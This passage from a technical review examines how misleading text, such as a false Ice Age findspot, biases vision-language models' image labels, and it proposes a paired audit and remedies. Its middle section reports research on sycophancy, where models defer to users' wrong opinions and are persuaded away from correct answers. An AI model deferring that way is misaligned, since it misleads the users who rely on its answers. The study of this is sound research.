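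The wording of an image-free test affects its result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. A model can therefore have several image-free baselines for the same question, and the one that asks for a guess may underestimate the model's language prior.

A model that scores well without images may still use an image when it has one. Researchers have to change the image to find out whether it affects the answer.

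### Answers that survive a blurred object

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, made such changes for six open models: two versions of LLaVA, Idefics3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Software located the object named in each question and blurred it. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next token $y$ with the clear image ($p$) and the blurred one ($p_\sigma$):

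$$\text{VSI} = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_\sigma(y)}$$

This visual sensitivity index is zero if the blur changes nothing. Zhang called a model insensitive to an image if the index was below 0.05. On three visual perception benchmarks, models were insensitive to 40% to 97% of the images, depending on the model and benchmark. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to only 6%, so the model was using the picture in some way.

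The image encoders captured information about the blur. On 83 images to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, probes on each model's own encoder distinguished blurred from clear versions with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most probable answer changed for only 2% to 11% of the same images. Zhang concludes that the language model often fails to use information that the encoder provides.

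That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The probe detected the blur, which doesn't establish whether the content needed to answer the question was still visible. A blurred dog is often still recognizable as a dog, so a model can be right to keep its answer. The threshold also allows sizeable shifts. With natural logarithms, a response still counts as insensitive if the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to just above 78%.

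Insensitivity also did not reliably indicate error. On a benchmark about whether objects were present, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10.5% of questions wrongly in the least sensitive fifth of the images and none in the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on a benchmark of basic visual details, where the error rate was 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

The measure could still help explain context-induced bias. If the bias arises partly because models make weak use of the image, labels should flip more often on images where blurring the object makes little difference under a neutral prompt. Different models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, so a tester could look for such images with an open model before testing a closed one.

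### Where the conflict is resolved

Findings from studies of model internals differ on how much the text dominates, partly because the studies measure different things. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B gave more attention to text tokens than to image tokens when producing the first token of its answers to science questions. Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not whether that information changes the answer.

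*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested influence more directly in nine VLMs, using cases where a picture conflicted with prior knowledge. It used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Replacing the values at the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of answers. In LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, replacing the values at the image tokens produced nearly all of the effect of replacing all the values. In Qwen2-VL, it produced 70% of that effect.

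In these conflicts, the information that decided the answer was mostly at the image positions. A false sentence in the prompt could still influence the answer. In that case, the picture conflicts with the user's text, and the text tokens hold the misleading information. Repeating the experiment with a neutral prompt and a gravel prompt would show which positions carry the effect of a stated era.

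### Learned deference to users

Training can also teach a generative VLM to agree with the user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) notes that researchers commonly attribute such sycophancy to training on human feedback that rewards agreement over truth. If this is why a model follows a stated era, the statement should have less effect when it comes from someone other than the user, or when the model has not had feedback training.

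The mechanism is better understood in text-only models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that a few early attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry the user's stated opinion. Switching them off greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions and left factual accuracy largely intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one.

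*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads in Gemma-3 most closely linked to sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, which contained the user's disagreement and the model's agreeable replies.

A findspot in a first question may not activate any of these heads, because it is neither an opinion about the label nor an objection to an earlier answer. The heads fit much better with the persuasion experiments, in which users insisted on a wrong answer. Deference is therefore a plausible cause when users state what they believe an object is, but the evidence that it explains the effect of an era phrase is weak.

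### Direct copying from the prompt

*Llama See, Llama Do* found contextual entrainment even in models without instruction training, so the effect does not require training on human feedback. Words from the context that started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1% could become 10 to 100 times as likely.

Such a large relative increase may still leave the answer unchanged. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital after reading about another country and its capital. The distracting text reduced the correct answer's log-odds lead over the distracting city from 10.76 to 7.69, which is still odds of about 2,200 to 1. Among possible next tokens, the distracting city's average rank rose from about 1,757 to about 38, but the correct answer stayed first.

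The same shift could matter more for an ambiguous picture. Suppose a neutral prompt gives the worn molar a 2.7% chance of being a mammoth's, as in the earlier example. A shift of 3.07 in log-odds would raise this to about 37%. That would not change the label by itself, but a small additional shift from another cause could.

*Llama See, Llama Do* also identifies the attention heads responsible for the copying. For the questions about capitals, it found 36 out of 1,024 heads, and switching them off returned the distracting city to an average rank of about 1,290. The model's other abilities declined only slightly. Other kinds of question involved different sets of heads, ranging from 3% to 11% of the total. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this search from single words to whole sentences.

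Evidence from VLMs is more limited, and Goyal and colleagues call entrainment in these models largely unexamined. The closest result comes from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers prompts that misstate the number or colour of objects in an image. Switching off selected attention heads reduced copying of a colour named in the prompt by up to 94.25%. It also shifted attention toward the image and made the models more likely to correct the prompt.

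As the gap between the stated number and the number in the picture grew, the models relied more on the image and gave the correct count. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* cites related work in which the influence of misleading text depended on its relevance and its position in the prompt. If the models were only repeating the text, how well it fits the picture would not matter, so they must make some comparison with the image before answering.

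Copying words from the prompt could explain the answer "Ice Age elephant", but copying alone can't turn "Ice Age gravel" into "mammoth". A researcher with an open VLM could switch off the copying heads and add the gravel sentence again. If "mammoth" remained as likely as before, the sentence must have influenced the label through association or some other route.

### Which visual evidence the prompt selects

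In the causes described so far, the text competes with the picture. A prompt can also change which visual features determine the label, as it did when InternVL-Chat 1.1 labeled the pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. A sentence mentioning gravel might similarly make a model give more weight to stains and less to the shape of the enamel ridges.

Gavrikov and colleagues found that the image encoders passed on information about both shape and texture, but that the language model relied almost entirely on one of them. In three models whose probabilities they could inspect, a single answer received nearly all the probability. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and texture labels in only 17.7% of cases. If a stated era influences the choice between labels, a model could switch to the wrong one and still assign it nearly all the probability.

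However, prompts had clear limits. They shifted the models toward texture more readily than toward shape, and even an automatic search for effective prompts did not make either cue irrelevant. For another pair of cues, coarse outlines and fine detail, the best prompts raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's reliance on outlines only from 34.5% to 38.6%. People showed similar limits in an earlier experiment that Gavrikov and colleagues cite. When told to ignore shape, they still gave shape-based answers about 70% of the time, down from 96%.

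All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the prompts either explicitly asked for a particular cue or came from a search designed to favour one. Nobody appears to have tested whether an era phrase has the same effect. A test would need photographs of the same molar with and without stains, each paired with a neutral prompt and a gravel prompt. If the gravel prompt shifted the margin equally for both photographs, it would have changed only the expectation from the text. A larger shift for the stained molar would suggest that the prompt also changed how the model weighed the stains.

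## How to test for the bias and what reduces it

Measuring context-induced bias doesn't require access to a model's internals. The test keeps each photograph fixed and changes only the accompanying text. For example, a tester can show the model photographs of modern bones with and without a false statement that they come from the Ice Age. Specialists must be able to recognize the bones as modern from the photograph alone, for instance by traces of soft tissue.

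### A paired test

Every prompt ends with the same question: "Is this bone modern or ancient? Answer 'modern', 'ancient' or 'cannot tell'." The tester asks it six times for each photograph:

| Prompt | Added sentence | Image | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | The bone | Starting accuracy |
| Neutral, repeated | None | The bone | How often answers change by chance |
| True context | "Found in last year's compost." | The bone | Whether the model can use correct information |
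| Misleading context | "Found in Ice Age gravel." | The bone | Errors that fit the false era |
| Irrelevant text | "The café closes at five." | The bone | The effect of adding any text |
| Misleading context, no picture | "Found in Ice Age gravel." | Plain grey | The answer that the text alone produces |

The added sentences are equally long, so length can't explain a difference between them. The true sentence must match each bone's record. Each prompt should start a new conversation, because a model that can read its earlier answer may repeat it. Several people should write the misleading sentences, because GPT-5.1's accuracy in Lai and Huang's experiment depended heavily on which model had written them.

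The tester repeats the neutral prompt because a model that can't identify a bone may guess "modern" in one run and "ancient" in the next. Without the repeat, the tester would mistakenly attribute that change to the sentence about gravel.

The test should also run in reverse, with ancient bones and a false modern findspot. If a model calls modern bones ancient after the gravel sentence and ancient bones modern after the compost sentence, its answers follow the text in both directions. If only the labels for the modern bones change, the model may default to "ancient" when uncertain, or the ancient bones may be easier to recognize.

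A change from "modern" to "cannot tell" loses a correct answer but is not a context-consistent error, so the tester should count it separately. Leaving it out would distort the result. Zhang and Wang avoided a similar problem in their location experiment, where models named a precise place more often when their confidence was high. Analysing only the precise answers would have selected the easier photographs.

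It is also best to decide in advance which results would invalidate the test. For their location claims, Zhang and Wang would have treated the test as invalid if models accepted more than 20% of claims when shown a photograph from another continent, or if the acceptance rate with a grey image came within 5 points of the normal rate. They also set two thresholds for an informative result. When the pooled result met only one, they reported it as inconclusive instead of moving the other.

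For a dual-encoder model such as CLIP, the tester adds the sentence stating the era or setting to both labels. The model can't output "cannot tell", but the gap between the two labels' scores shows how close the decision was.

### A worked audit

In an invented audit, a model labels 160 of 200 modern bones correctly under the neutral prompt. With the false era, 40 of those 160 become "ancient", while 4 of the other 40 become correct:

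| | Correct with false era | Wrong with false era | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under neutral prompt | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong under neutral prompt | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The flip rate is 40/160, or 25%. Overall accuracy falls by less, 18 percentage points (from 80% to 62%), because it is calculated over all 200 bones and includes the four corrections.

The irrelevant café sentence turns 8 of the 160 correct answers (5%) into "ancient". Subtracting this from the gravel sentence's 25% leaves an excess of 20 percentage points, the part of the flip rate that depends on what the gravel sentence means. If repeating the neutral prompt also turned about 8 answers into "ancient", those flips would be chance variation, and the café sentence would have had no detectable effect of its own.

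McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the false era changed accuracy by more than chance would. It uses only the bones whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from correct to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to correct:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(40 - 4)^2}{40 + 4} = \frac{1296}{44} \approx 29.5$$

If the false era made no difference, about 22 of the 44 changes would go each way. A test statistic above 3.84 would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one of 29.5 or higher about six times in 100 million.

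This result shows that the false era lowered accuracy, but any added text might have done the same. To rule that out, the tester compares the false era with the café sentence on the same 160 bones. The test statistic depends on how many bones flipped with both. If all 8 bones that flipped with the café sentence also flipped with the false era, $b = 32$ and $c = 0$, and the statistic is 32. If none did, $b = 40$ and $c = 8$, and the statistic is 21.3. In either case, the false era has a clear effect beyond that of added text.

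With 160 bones, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 18% to 32%. Even if an audit found no flips, the true rate could still be nearly 2%.

These calculations assume that the photographs are independent, which is false if the 200 photographs show only 50 bones from different angles. Zhang and Wang treated each site as one unit because photographs from the same street produce similar errors. Their standard errors were then 0.9 to 1.8 times as large as when each answer counted as a unit. A standard error 1.8 times as large would divide the McNemar statistic by 1.8², from 29.5 to 9.1, which would still be significant.

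### How the answer format changes the score

A model's accuracy on the same photographs can vary widely depending on the answers it may choose from. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o on 625 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 625 classes. It scored 99.6% with four options and random wrong answers, 90.7% when the wrong answers were ones an ordinary image classifier often confused with the right one, and 74.7% when it could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

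A flip rate depends on the options in the same way. If the list for an elephant molar were "elephant, bicycle, teapot, violin", the gravel sentence could hardly cause an error. A more useful list would contain the right label, a similar label that fits the false context, a similar label that doesn't, and "cannot tell". The era is having an effect if the added text moves the model mainly toward the label that fits the false context, here "mammoth". If the model moves toward both wrong labels equally, the text is confusing it in general.

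Free answers create a different problem, because someone has to match them to labels. Kisel and colleagues did this by turning each answer and each label into a vector and picking the nearest label. They compared free answers with answers chosen from the full list of 1,000:

| Accuracy on 31,250 ImageNet photographs (Kisel and colleagues) | From the list, exact match | From the list, nearest label | Free answer, nearest label | Answers outside the list |
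|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 were almost equal when an answer had to match the list exactly, but Qwen3-VL led by more than 9 points with free answers. LLaVA-OneVision lost many points because it wrote labels that were not on the list. If added context made a model write longer answers, exact matching could count some correct answers as errors. Nearest-label matching is also risky for the tooth, since it might map "fossil elephant" to either "elephant" or "mammoth".

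When a second model grades free-form answers, it should not be shown which text came with the picture. Lai and Huang had their grader regrade 1,799 answers without this information. The new grades matched the earlier ones for 92.5% of the answers given with true or irrelevant text, but only 85.7% of those given with false text.

The reference labels need checking too. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the photographs and found that ImageNet's original label did not apply to 9.6% of them. Another 4.3% showed nothing from the reannotated label set. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% when measured against the new labels. The annotators then rechecked difficult cases where GPT-4o still disagreed, and accepted its label, alone or alongside others, about half the time. In the bone audit, a specialist who doesn't know the prompts should therefore re-examine every bone whose label changed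 with the prompt.

### Confidence before and after the context

A model's confidence under the neutral prompt may help predict which answers will change. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) varied prompt features that should not matter, such as wording, option order and option letters. These features changed GPT-4o's measured uncertainty most on questions where the model was less confident to begin with. On those questions, a single prompt tended to make the model look more certain than it was. The pattern was weaker for Qwen2-VL and reversed for the option letters.

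None of those prompts stated an era, but the finding is a reason to report flips separately for confident and unconfident answers. If the model was confident about 100 of the 160 bones, and 10 of those answers flipped compared with 30 of the other 60, the flip rates would be 10% and 50%. A museum whose photographs are mostly clear would probably see a rate closer to 10% than to the overall 25%.

Measuring probabilities can also reveal changes that don't alter the label. In the persuasion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, among the answers that InternVL3-8B never changed, the share with more than 99% confidence fell from 84.9% to 38.8% after four rounds of misleading messages. When the model did change its answer, its confidence in the new one was often high, so a confidence threshold would have missed many of the errors.

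### Telling the model to trust the picture

The remedies differ greatly in cost:

| Remedy | Extra cost for each image |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely on the picture or doubt the text | One sentence |
| Describing the picture before reading the context | A second call to the model |
| Averaging over reworded prompts | 10 to 30 calls |
| Subtracting the text-only answer | A second run with a blank image, and access to probabilities |
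| Retrieving reference images | A labelled collection, dozens of extra images and, in practice, training |
| Training on conflicting pairs | None after training |

Zhang and colleagues added a reminder to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It told the model to "carefully examine the image" and keep its answer consistent with what it saw. All four models had started with 100% accuracy, so it is possible to calculate how much of the loss the reminder recovered:

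| Average accuracy after one misleading message (Zhang and colleagues) | No reminder | Reminder | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 89.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 74.6% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 36.0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 22.9% | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to benefit more from the reminder, which is true in percentage points, but those models also had much more to regain. As a share of what each model had lost, the reminder helped the strongest model most and left GPT-4o mini almost as easy to mislead as before. Zhang and colleagues did not test the reminder with true messages, so it may also have made the models less willing to accept a valid correction.

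GeoContext tested a warning about hints that were all true, though imprecise. Zhang and Wang warned models that the place the user named might be inaccurate and told them to rely mainly on the picture. They compared answers with and without the warning on 8,215 matched pairs. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.2% at easily recognized sites. At hard sites it rose by less than half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

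The warning reduced the share of answers that repeated the hint from 29.4% to 21.0% at hard sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at easy ones. Doubting the text helped only when the image contained better evidence. Models still benefited from good hints, as accuracy with the nearest hints was 50.6% without the warning and 50.7% with it. The only measurable drawback was that answers became less precise, with the share that identified a building falling from 27.9% to 24.7%.

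With a warning, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL-235B each gained more than 6 points at the easy sites, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only 0.4. A warning that helps one model may therefore do little for another, even one from the same company.

Stronger instructions had much larger effects on the odd pictures in Lai and Huang's experiment. Their ordinary prompt told models to prefer the picture, but GPT-5.1 scored only 7.9% when the accompanying sentence was false. A warning that the text might be fabricated raised the score to 48.5%, and an instruction to ignore conflicting text raised it to 57.3%. Asking the model to list the evidence from the picture and from the text separately before answering worked best, raising the score to 73.5%.

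Zhang and Wang's evidence checklist, by contrast, had no detectable effect. Three models had to note visible clues such as architecture, vegetation and writing before naming the place. They filled in the checklist almost every time, but accuracy did not change at hard sites and rose by an insignificant 1 point at easy ones. The checklist covered only the picture, whereas GPT-5.1's list also included the text's claim, which exposed the contradiction with the visual evidence. In addition, the GeoContext hints were true, so there was often no contradiction to find.

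General step-by-step reasoning is less dependable. In Lai and Huang's experiment, it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text to 48.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66.7% to 46.2% and Qwen3-VL Instruct's from 77.8% to 55.5%. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to either justify or reject the false text.

Instructions do little when the misleading expectation comes from the subject rather than the prompt. Vo and colleagues asked models to double-check their counts of altered logos and animals, or to rely only on details in the image, but accuracy improved only slightly. Giving them examples of other altered pictures did not help, and some models' output included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Removing the background worked much better, cutting the share of answers that matched the familiar version from 75.7% to 35.1%. Cropping a photograph is therefore worth trying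 when the visible setting causes the bias.

### Describing the picture before reading the context

A model that describes a picture before reading the context can compare the context with its description. Lai and Huang built a two-step method on this idea. In the first call, the model receives the picture and the question without the context, and writes a description with a confidence score. In the second call, it receives the question, the context and the description, but not the picture. Under the instructions, it should prefer the description in a conflict if the confidence score was above 0.7, and may use the context if the score was below 0.4 or the relevant detail was described as not visible.

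| Accuracy on odd pictures (Lai and Huang) | False text, one step | False text, two steps | True text, one step | True text, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 84.2% | 17.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 86.4% | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 41.7% | 80.0% | 22.0% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 79.9% | 29.3% | 67.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 58.8% | 38.3% | 55.5% |
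| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 77.8% | 68.0% | 60.1% | 68.5% |

The method improved five of the six models when the text was false and all six when it was true. But five models still scored lower with a true sentence than with a false one, even though the true sentence described what was in the picture, so the gains don't show that the models can use correct context. The method took about 1.5 times as long as a single call.

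GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% on these pictures with no text at all, so most of its rise to 84.2% came from something other than resisting the false sentence. The two steps probably also helped it identify what was strange in the picture, whatever the text said. The gains may be much smaller for an ordinary photograph of a tooth.

Hiding the false sentence during the first call explains only part of the effect. When Lai and Huang let the models read it in that call as well, GPT-5.1 still reached 63.7% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.8%. Hiding the sentence therefore added about 20 points for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini, but it lowered Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 64.0% to 58.8%.

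When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences instead of Gemini, the method helped GPT-5.1 (68% to 85%) but hurt the other three models that Lai and Huang tested. Qwen3-VL Instruct fell from 84% to 68% and Kimi-K2.5 from 88% to 72%. Most of the sentences already failed to mislead these models, and the extra step caused more errors than it prevented. An attempt to choose automatically when to use the method did worse on average than always using it.

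Many of the remaining errors came from descriptions that lacked detail. Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly named a cricket in one step, but called it a "grasshopper or katydid" when the task was split into two steps. Missing detail is a serious problem when identifying species and fossils. If the first call describes an elephant molar only as "a large grinding tooth with ridges", the description fits a mammoth equally well. The second call has no picture to check, so the gravel sentence could determine the label. A tester could ask the first call for a label as well as a description, or supply the picture again in the second.

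### Averaging over prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether averaging over many versions of a prompt gives a better measure of GPT-4o's confidence. They used 1,000 images each from the VL-Checklist and CREPE collections and asked the model to pick a true description from four. They scored each method by AUROC, which measures how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

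| Quality of GPT-4o's confidence ranking (Liu and colleagues) | Calls | VL-Checklist | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| Same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Reworded prompts | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Reworded, reordered and relabelled | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| Resized, rotated and noisy images | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

The benefit came from varying the prompt, since repeating the same one made little difference. Better confidence scores could help a museum decide which labels to send to a specialist. But the results measure how well confidence identifies errors, not how many errors the model makes.

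Averaging can't remove a bias that every version shares. Suppose that the log-odds of "mammoth" under wording $i$ are $m + c + e_i$, where $m$ is the answer without context, $c$ is the effect of the gravel sentence and $e_i$ is the effect of the wording. The average over $n$ wordings is

$$m + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

As $n$ grows, the last term approaches its average, but $c$ stays the same. Thirty versions of "Found in Ice Age gravel" would therefore give a steadier estimate of the biased answer. Mixing in neutral prompts would reduce $c$, but it would also reduce the effect of true context by the same proportion.

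### Subtracting the text-only answer

If a model gives nearly the same answer with a blank image, the picture has contributed little. Contrastive decoding uses this comparison to increase the picture's influence while the model writes. Lai and Huang mention a version that compares the original picture with a distorted one, but they did not test it. With a blank image and two labels, the adjustment is

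$$m_{\text{adj}} = m_c + \alpha\,(m_c - b_c)$$

Here $m_c$ is the log-odds of "mammoth" with the picture and the context, $b_c$ is the log-odds with a blank image and the same context, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The difference in brackets is the picture's contribution.

In the earlier example, a biased model assigns 95% probability to "mammoth" for a clear elephant molar. If it assigns 99% with a blank image, the picture has lowered the log-odds of "mammoth" from 4.60 to 2.94. With $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted probability of "mammoth" is 78%, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is 41%, so the label changes to "elephant". If the picture had made no difference, the formula would leave the probability at 95% for any $\alpha$.

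The same setting would distort a correct answer. For the worn molar with a true findspot, a sound model gives 50% with the real image and 90% with a blank one. Setting $\alpha = 2$ lowers the 50% to about 1%, below the 2.7% the model would give with no context. The formula discounts everything that comes from the text, whether the findspot is true or false.

The adjustment also depends on which token probabilities a provider reveals. Liu and colleagues could obtain the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but some providers reveal only the probability of the token the model chose, so users of those models can't make the adjustment directly.

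### Retrieving reference images

A model that receives labelled examples with a photograph doesn't have to rely on what it learned about each species in training. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to identify wildlife. An image encoder searches 400,000 labelled iNaturalist pictures and selects the 16 species most similar to the one in the photograph, with four pictures of each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then compares these pictures with the photograph and either names one of the species or reports that none matches.

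References can help even an untrained model. With labelled pictures of cars to compare, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 83.6% of car models correctly, while a version about ten times its size identified only 3.5% without references. But the untrained model made poor use of the wildlife references. On 10,000 photographs, each of a different species, it scored 24.9%, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most similar species. It scored 32.8% with four candidates and one picture of each, so the additional references seem to have reduced its accuracy. After Wang and colleagues trained the model on examples of such comparisons, its accuracy with 16 candidates rose to 57.8%. Further training on difficult cases raised it to 60.1%.

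Once trained, DeepTaxon could use more references, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the candidates to 32 required 128 reference pictures for each photograph and added only 1.6 points. The system also can't name a species that the search failed to find.

Wang and colleagues did not test false eras or habitats, so DeepTaxon's effect on context-induced bias is unknown. They also didn't give the model a stated location, so the experiment doesn't show whether true context still helps. Reference pictures could plausibly help with the molar, because the model could compare its enamel ridges with those of labelled elephant and mammoth teeth, provided the collection contains both. If a museum searched only its Ice Age drawers because the note mentioned Ice Age gravel, the false context would still limit the possible answers.

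### Training on conflicting pairs

Training could teach a model to notice when the text and the picture disagree. Lai and Huang's results suggest that training matters, because the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL adopted the false claim in the text almost four times as often as the Instruct version, though both come from the same base family. Details of the two versions' training are unavailable, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

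DeepTaxon's training included a related kind of conflict, in which the list of candidates did not contain the right species and the correct response was to reject every label. About 22% of its first 76,621 training examples were of this kind. Training raised the rejection rate from 16.3% to 49.4% for flowers missing from the collection, but only from 13.2% to 15.6% for missing butterflies. The trained model still usually chose a label when the wrong candidates looked similar enough.

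The mix of true and false text in the training data would determine how far the model trusts a note. Suppose that each note names one of two labels and is right with probability $p$. A sound reasoner should then shift its log-odds toward that label by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If half of the notes in training are false, $p$ is 0.5 and the shift is zero. The model would learn to ignore notes, even for a worn tooth that can't be identified from the picture. If 95% of the notes are right, the shift should be 2.94, which multiplies the odds by 19. Training data should therefore include mostly true notes, with enough conflicting notes on clear pictures for the model to learn when to rely on the picture instead.

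### When a remedy is worth using

The true-context prompt in the bone audit shows what a remedy might cost. Suppose that the model labels 180 of the 200 bones correctly with true context, compared with 160 under the neutral prompt and 124 with the false era. Removing all context would give 160 correct labels whatever the records say. If a share $q$ of the records is false, keeping the context gives an average of

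$$180(1 - q) + 124q = 180 - 56q$$

This is below 160 only if $q$ exceeds about 36%. In a collection with a smaller share of false records, deleting the context would cause more errors than it prevents.

With a more selective remedy, the model might label 176 bones correctly when given true context and 150 when given false context. Compared with the untreated model, that is four fewer with true context and 26 more with false context. The remedy would raise average accuracy only if more than about 13% of the records were false. With 5% false records, the untreated model would average 177.2 correct labels and the treated one 174.7.

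A curator might still choose the remedy, because a wrong label is harder to notice when it matches an incorrect record than when it contradicts the record.
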